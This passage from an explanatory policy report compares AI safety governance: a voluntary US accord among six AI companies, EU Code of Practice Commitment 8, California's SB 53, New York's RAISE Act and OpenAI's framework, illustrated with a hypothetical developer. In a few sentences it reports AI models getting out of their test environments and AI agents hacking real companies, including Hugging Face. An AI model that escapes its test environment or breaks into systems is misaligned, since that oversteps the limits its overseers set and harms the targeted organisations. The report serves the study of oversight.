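| An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed | Second or third line | Whom the team reports to, and whether it may test controls it helped design |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | None of the three lines | Who qualifies, what they can see and who reads their findings |
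| An independent board committee that receives everyone's reports | The board | Whether it can halt a release |

The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to models that never get a release review. The companies also promise to keep their models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

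The second layer both tests whether controls work and gets them repaired, but the three lines model gives the first job to auditors and the second to management. If one Larkfield team orders a new virus filter and then tests it, that team is checking its own work. The committee is supposed to hear from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the companies had something like internal audit in mind. However, they do not promise to separate the team from management.

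In the third layer, a company can choose either an auditor or an evaluator to assess whether its controls work. An evaluator might attack Larkfield's filter, while an auditor might check that every conversation passes through it. OpenAI could argue that its embedded assessors already satisfy this layer, though none of them checks whether the company follows its own safety practices.

The largest gap is the release decision. All four layers check whether controls are working as intended, but none covers whether the residual risk is acceptable or who decides that. Larkfield could keep every promise in the Accord and still launch on 14 May with a filter that stops 93% of attacks, if that is what the company designed the filter to do. The unclear volunteer trial might not count as an "issue", because it is not a fault in a control. Even when the auditors find an issue, the companies have not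 promised to fix it before launch.

### The deadlines for December and January

The September text had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced some after meeting the six companies, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. Each company agreed to:

- form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026;
- announce by the same day how it will put its internal controls in place;
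- have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027;
- "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance.

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have no new standards to audit against. If the auditor helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. The committee could also meet before the standards exist, or on the day they take effect.

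The dates are still useful because some are easy to check. On 1 January a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will find that hard to hide.

### Whether a voluntary accord helps

The Accord has no legal force, though President Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that no federal agency supervises the Accord and that a company that ignores it faces no penalty.

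Supporters can point out that the companies accepted a principle they could have resisted, that management should not be the only judge of its own controls. The National Law Review adds that a duty to have working controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules, which new technology can make obsolete. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, though it leaves other questions unanswered. The signatories also wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, so the Accord could become a starting point for legislation.

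The main criticism is that each company chooses and pays its own auditor and does not have to publish the results. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They are supposed to develop standards together at regular meetings, so the companies being audited will help decide what counts as a good audit.

Earlier voluntary promises, such as the safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit and OpenAI's promise to give assessors employee-like access, have had mixed results. The Accord will therefore probably produce teams, auditors and committees, but it gives outsiders little reason to expect that any of them could delay a launch. It may have the largest effect at companies that had promised the least, such as Meta.

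### Commitment 8 of the European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is much more specific about who does what. Commitment 8 assigns responsibility for "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. It divides the work much as the three lines model does: research and product executives own the risks, a separate executive supports and monitors their work, internal audit provides assurance, and a board committee or similar body has oversight.

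The Accord has no equivalent of the code's separate risk executive, the person most likely to argue with Larkfield's product lead before a launch. The code does not strictly require this role, but a company that organises itself differently has to show that its arrangement also defines the four responsibilities clearly. Smaller companies can give oversight to a single director and have the board assess the process periodically, without an internal audit team.

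The company's board must also oversee whether the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team short of computing power, as Jan Leike's was at OpenAI, could cite this rule. The code also asks for a "healthy risk culture". Its examples of evidence include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, people using the reporting channels, and the company not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks.

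Commitment 8 does not say who can stop a release. A separate commitment lets a company proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable by criteria it wrote itself, with a safety margin for uncertainties such as tests that understate a model's abilities. That rule would make it harder for Larkfield to treat eleven against seven as good news, but the company's own executives could still set the size of the margin.

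Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

### How Europe enforces the code

The Commission enforces the AI Act, and companies can use the code to show that they comply. Meta still has to comply but must show it in another way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

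A company that follows the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each new model, with no redactions except those national security law requires. The report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could matter more than the company's summary. For example, five transcripts from Larkfield's volunteer trial might be enough for an official to notice that the model's search tool kept failing. The AI Office can also ask for a company's records of key decisions about systemic risk, which could show whether a reviewer objected and who overruled the objection.

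The company must also name the outside evaluators it used or justify using none. The Accord does not define "independent", but the code defines an independent evaluator as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. An evaluator that gets most of its income from one developer would have trouble meeting that definition.

The AI Office does not approve launches. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith can send the full version up to 15 business days later if it first provides an interim report. That could be too late for a fast-moving danger. A model that a company only uses internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2, may never need its own report, although the code's rule about acceptable risk also covers development and use.

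Enforcement will also depend on staff. In a statement published with the European Commission's text, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They worried that its existing staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of watching the frontier of AI development.

### California's SB 53

California passed SB 53 after its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (Goodwin, 2025) compares the two. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

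These companies must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the official digest on CalMatters. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these processes and the company's use of outside assessors, and the company must comply with what it publishes.

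California therefore requires a review before deployment but leaves its design to the company. Larkfield could write that its chief executive reviews the evidence alone, and it would then be legally required to follow that process. The law firm ZwillGen notes that companies must also disclose whether outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but the law does not require them to use any.

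SB 53 goes further than the European code on internal use in one respect, because it requires large developers to send California's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, normally every three months. The state can therefore learn about a model that has no release date.

A law that makes companies keep their own promises also gives them a reason to promise less. For example, if a framework no longer names a governance body, as is the case with Google's, it is harder to prove that the body failed to meet. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI reads that requirement more narrowly, so a regulator would have to determine what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law.

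Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives examples of likely violations: not publishing or updating the framework, leaving out required disclosures, and not reporting serious incidents. A company could avoid all of these and still release a dangerous model. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether disclosure is enough to address catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation. Larkfield's executive expects a five-week delay to cost $10 million. Europe could fine Larkfield €30 million if its revenue were €1 billion a year.

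The law lets staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents sue if the company punishes them for a protected report. Once they make an initial case, the company has to prove that it had other grounds for the punishment. The law protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside assessors such as METR, so a reviewer whose job includes talking to those assessors gets less protection for those conversations.

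### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to closely match California's law. From January 2027, the act will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers their internal governance. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will oversee the developers.

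The bill the legislature first passed would have banned companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could then have judged the decision to release a model. The final version dropped the ban, so the state can punish a company for breaking its own framework or hiding information, but not simply for judging the risk badly.

The summer's incidents have increased the pressure for stronger rules. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), lawmakers behind three state laws called the hacking of real companies by AI agents a "warning shot". SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

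### What a regulator could check in OpenAI's framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with the European and Californian rules. Its section on responsibility is short and refers readers to the 2025 Preparedness Framework for details. By contrast, METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, follows Commitment 8 with separate sections on responsibilities, resources and risk culture.

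A regulator who had only OpenAI's two documents could answer some questions and not others:

| Question | Answer in the documents | What else the regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision? | The chief executive or a designated person | The name of the person who decided on each model |
| Did the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) object? | OpenAI promises to document the group's advice | The advice, with dates |
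| Does the executive who monitors risk also run research or products? | The Preparedness Framework does not settle this | Job descriptions and reporting lines |
| Does anyone audit the process? | SaferAI found no mention of internal audit in the Preparedness Framework | Audit plans and findings, if there are any |
| Why was the residual risk acceptable? | OpenAI promises to write down its reasons | The reasons, and the evidence behind them |

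The reference to the older document causes two further problems. OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the rules on who decides could change without any edit to the section that refers to them. The two sets of rules also define harm differently. California counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so its financial threshold is at least a hundred times higher. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that governments disagree on definitions that seem minor but matter. A regulator should ask OpenAI who signs off on a model that might help someone kill 200 people, because the Californian law covers that risk but the SAG's process doesn't clearly apply to it.

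The most informative check would use OpenAI's records. For each of OpenAI's last ten major deployments, including internal ones, a regulator could ask for the Safety Advisory Group's (SAG's) advice, the final decision, and the dates of the advice, the decision and first use. If the SAG never saw some of the models, or advised only after staff had started using them, the regulator would have found a failure without having to judge how dangerous any model was. If the SAG approved all ten on time, the regulator would still have to read its reasoning to see whether it had challenged anything.
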